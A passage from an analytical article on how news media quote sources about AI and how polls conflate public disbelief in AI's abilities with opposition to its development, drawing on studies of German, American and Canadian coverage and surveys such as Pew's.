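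Technology companies have large press offices, but they also hire people who are already well known, so industry ties may not have caused the attention. One good interview can also lead to many more. Journalists told the Reuters Institute that when they are short of time they go back to anyone who speaks well, and one admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets.

Later studies differ on how far industry dominates. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 per cent of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles on AI from early 2024 worked in commercial technology. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, found that business and science each accounted for 30 per cent of the 1,247 speakers quoted in ten German newspapers between November 2022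 and April 2024. Counting scientists with apparent ties to companies as business people changed the shares to 34 per cent for business and 26 per cent for science.

A person's share of media attention to AI depends on the total used. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, each accounted for under 3 per cent of the speakers in the German study, and 83 per cent of the people quoted appeared only once. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by Carma, a company that sells media analysis, gives Altman 33 per cent and Musk 27 per cent in 12,000 articles from 2025. But those are shares of the coverage of AI leaders, a much smaller total than everyone quoted about AI.

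None of these studies recorded whether the speakers were sceptics, and a speaker's employer is not a reliable guide to their opinion. For example, Lüders and colleagues explain their method with several quotations, including Altman's warning that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited". They reasonably count him as a speaker from business with expertise in developing AI, but he was also expressing doubt about what AI could do.

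In Canada, the same prominent researchers stayed in the news while their message about AI changed. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) criticises newspapers for relying, between 2012 and 2021, on a few researchers who promoted AI. Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, while the most-cited critic, the physicist Stephen Hawking, had 71 mentions. Hawking is an awkward example of a critic because he feared that AI would become too powerful. By December 2025, prominent people in Canadian technology were blaming Bengio and Hinton for the country's slow adoption of AI, according to *They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem* (Patriquin, 2025). Counting names would not have revealed this change.

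Other researchers have studied what articles say instead of whom they quote. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal in the year to June 2022. Claims that AI had fallen short of expectations were more common than grandiose ones, and 53 per cent of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings. This gives Mounk's complaint some support, but the articles predate ChatGPT, and doubts about AI's ability were easier to justify then. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product described, 71 per cent emphasised benefits, compared with 12 per cent of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

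The share of news coverage that mentions extinction risk can't be soundly compared with the share of researchers who worry about it, because an article can cover several harms and a person can hold a view without ranking it first. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language articles about harms from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and found existential risk in 7.2 per cent of them. That is about twice the share of researchers' answers that mentioned it as a top worry (3.4 per cent), which would suggest over-reporting, but about a seventh of the share of ESPAI respondents who saw at least a 10 per cent risk (half), which would suggest neglect.

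A proper test would start with one claim, such as "AI will be able to do most office jobs by 2035". Researchers would ask a sample of experts in the field whether they doubt the claim, and over the same months record the view of everyone quoted on it in a fixed set of outlets. They would also have to separate people quoted as authorities from people quoted as targets, since an article that mocks a sceptic still adds to sceptics' share of the quotations.

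### Disbelief and opposition

Outside the profession, people often use "scepticism" to mean both disbelief and opposition, which can move in opposite directions. Disbelief is doubt that AI can do what others claim. Opposition is the wish that companies would build less AI, build it more slowly or not build it at all.

Axios' *The three realities of AI* (April 2026) divides people into power users, doubters and resisters. Power users run AI agents around the clock. Doubters still think of AI as glitchy chatbots and have not used its full capabilities. Resisters understand AI, believe they know where it is heading and want no part of it. A better demonstration might win over a doubter, but it could make a resister more determined. The division is a journalist's sketch with no figures for the size of each group, and some people will fit none of them.

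Many doubters may simply have seen different evidence. Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, told his followers that many people had judged AI by a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. By the definition used for experts, these people are not hardened, because they haven't seen the evidence that should change their minds.

Opposition to AI has grown. According to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, negative views of AI in YouGov polling rose from 34 per cent to just over 50 per cent in three years. In a 2026 poll for The Economist, more than 70 per cent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, including 68 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats. Few of these people can also believe that progress has stalled. But the trend is not worldwide. Across countries, the share of people who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 to 59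 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

Negative views can rise even while disbelief falls. In this example the totals roughly match the YouGov figures, and everything else is invented:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI can do little | 40% | 20% |
| Of these, have a negative view | 25% | 25% |
| Think AI can do a lot | 60% | 80% |
| Of these, have a negative view | 40% | 56% |
| Total with a negative view | 34% | 50% |

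Half of the disbelievers have changed their minds about what AI can do, and the public has become more hostile to it. A newspaper that reported only the last row might call this growing scepticism, and a reader could take it as evidence that the public was in denial.

Experts and the public differ mainly in how they feel about AI's effects. In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared the views of American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts in the United States. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The public was also more likely to think that AI would lead to fewer jobs (64 per cent, compared with 39 per cent of the experts). Someone who expects AI to replace many workers thinks it can do their work, so on this question the public attributed more power to AI than the experts did.

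Some experts also see both high risks and high benefits in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and others of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41 per cent held this view. Only 21 per cent of the public did.

In a newsletter at the end of 2025, Fortune's Sharon Goldman wrote that she uses generative AI every day and finds it incredibly impressive, but she thinks public scepticism is a rational response to what is at stake, including jobs, costs and the question of who benefits. If pollsters asked her only whether her view of AI was positive or negative, they could not record that position. They would have to ask separately what she thinks AI can do and whether she wants companies to build it.
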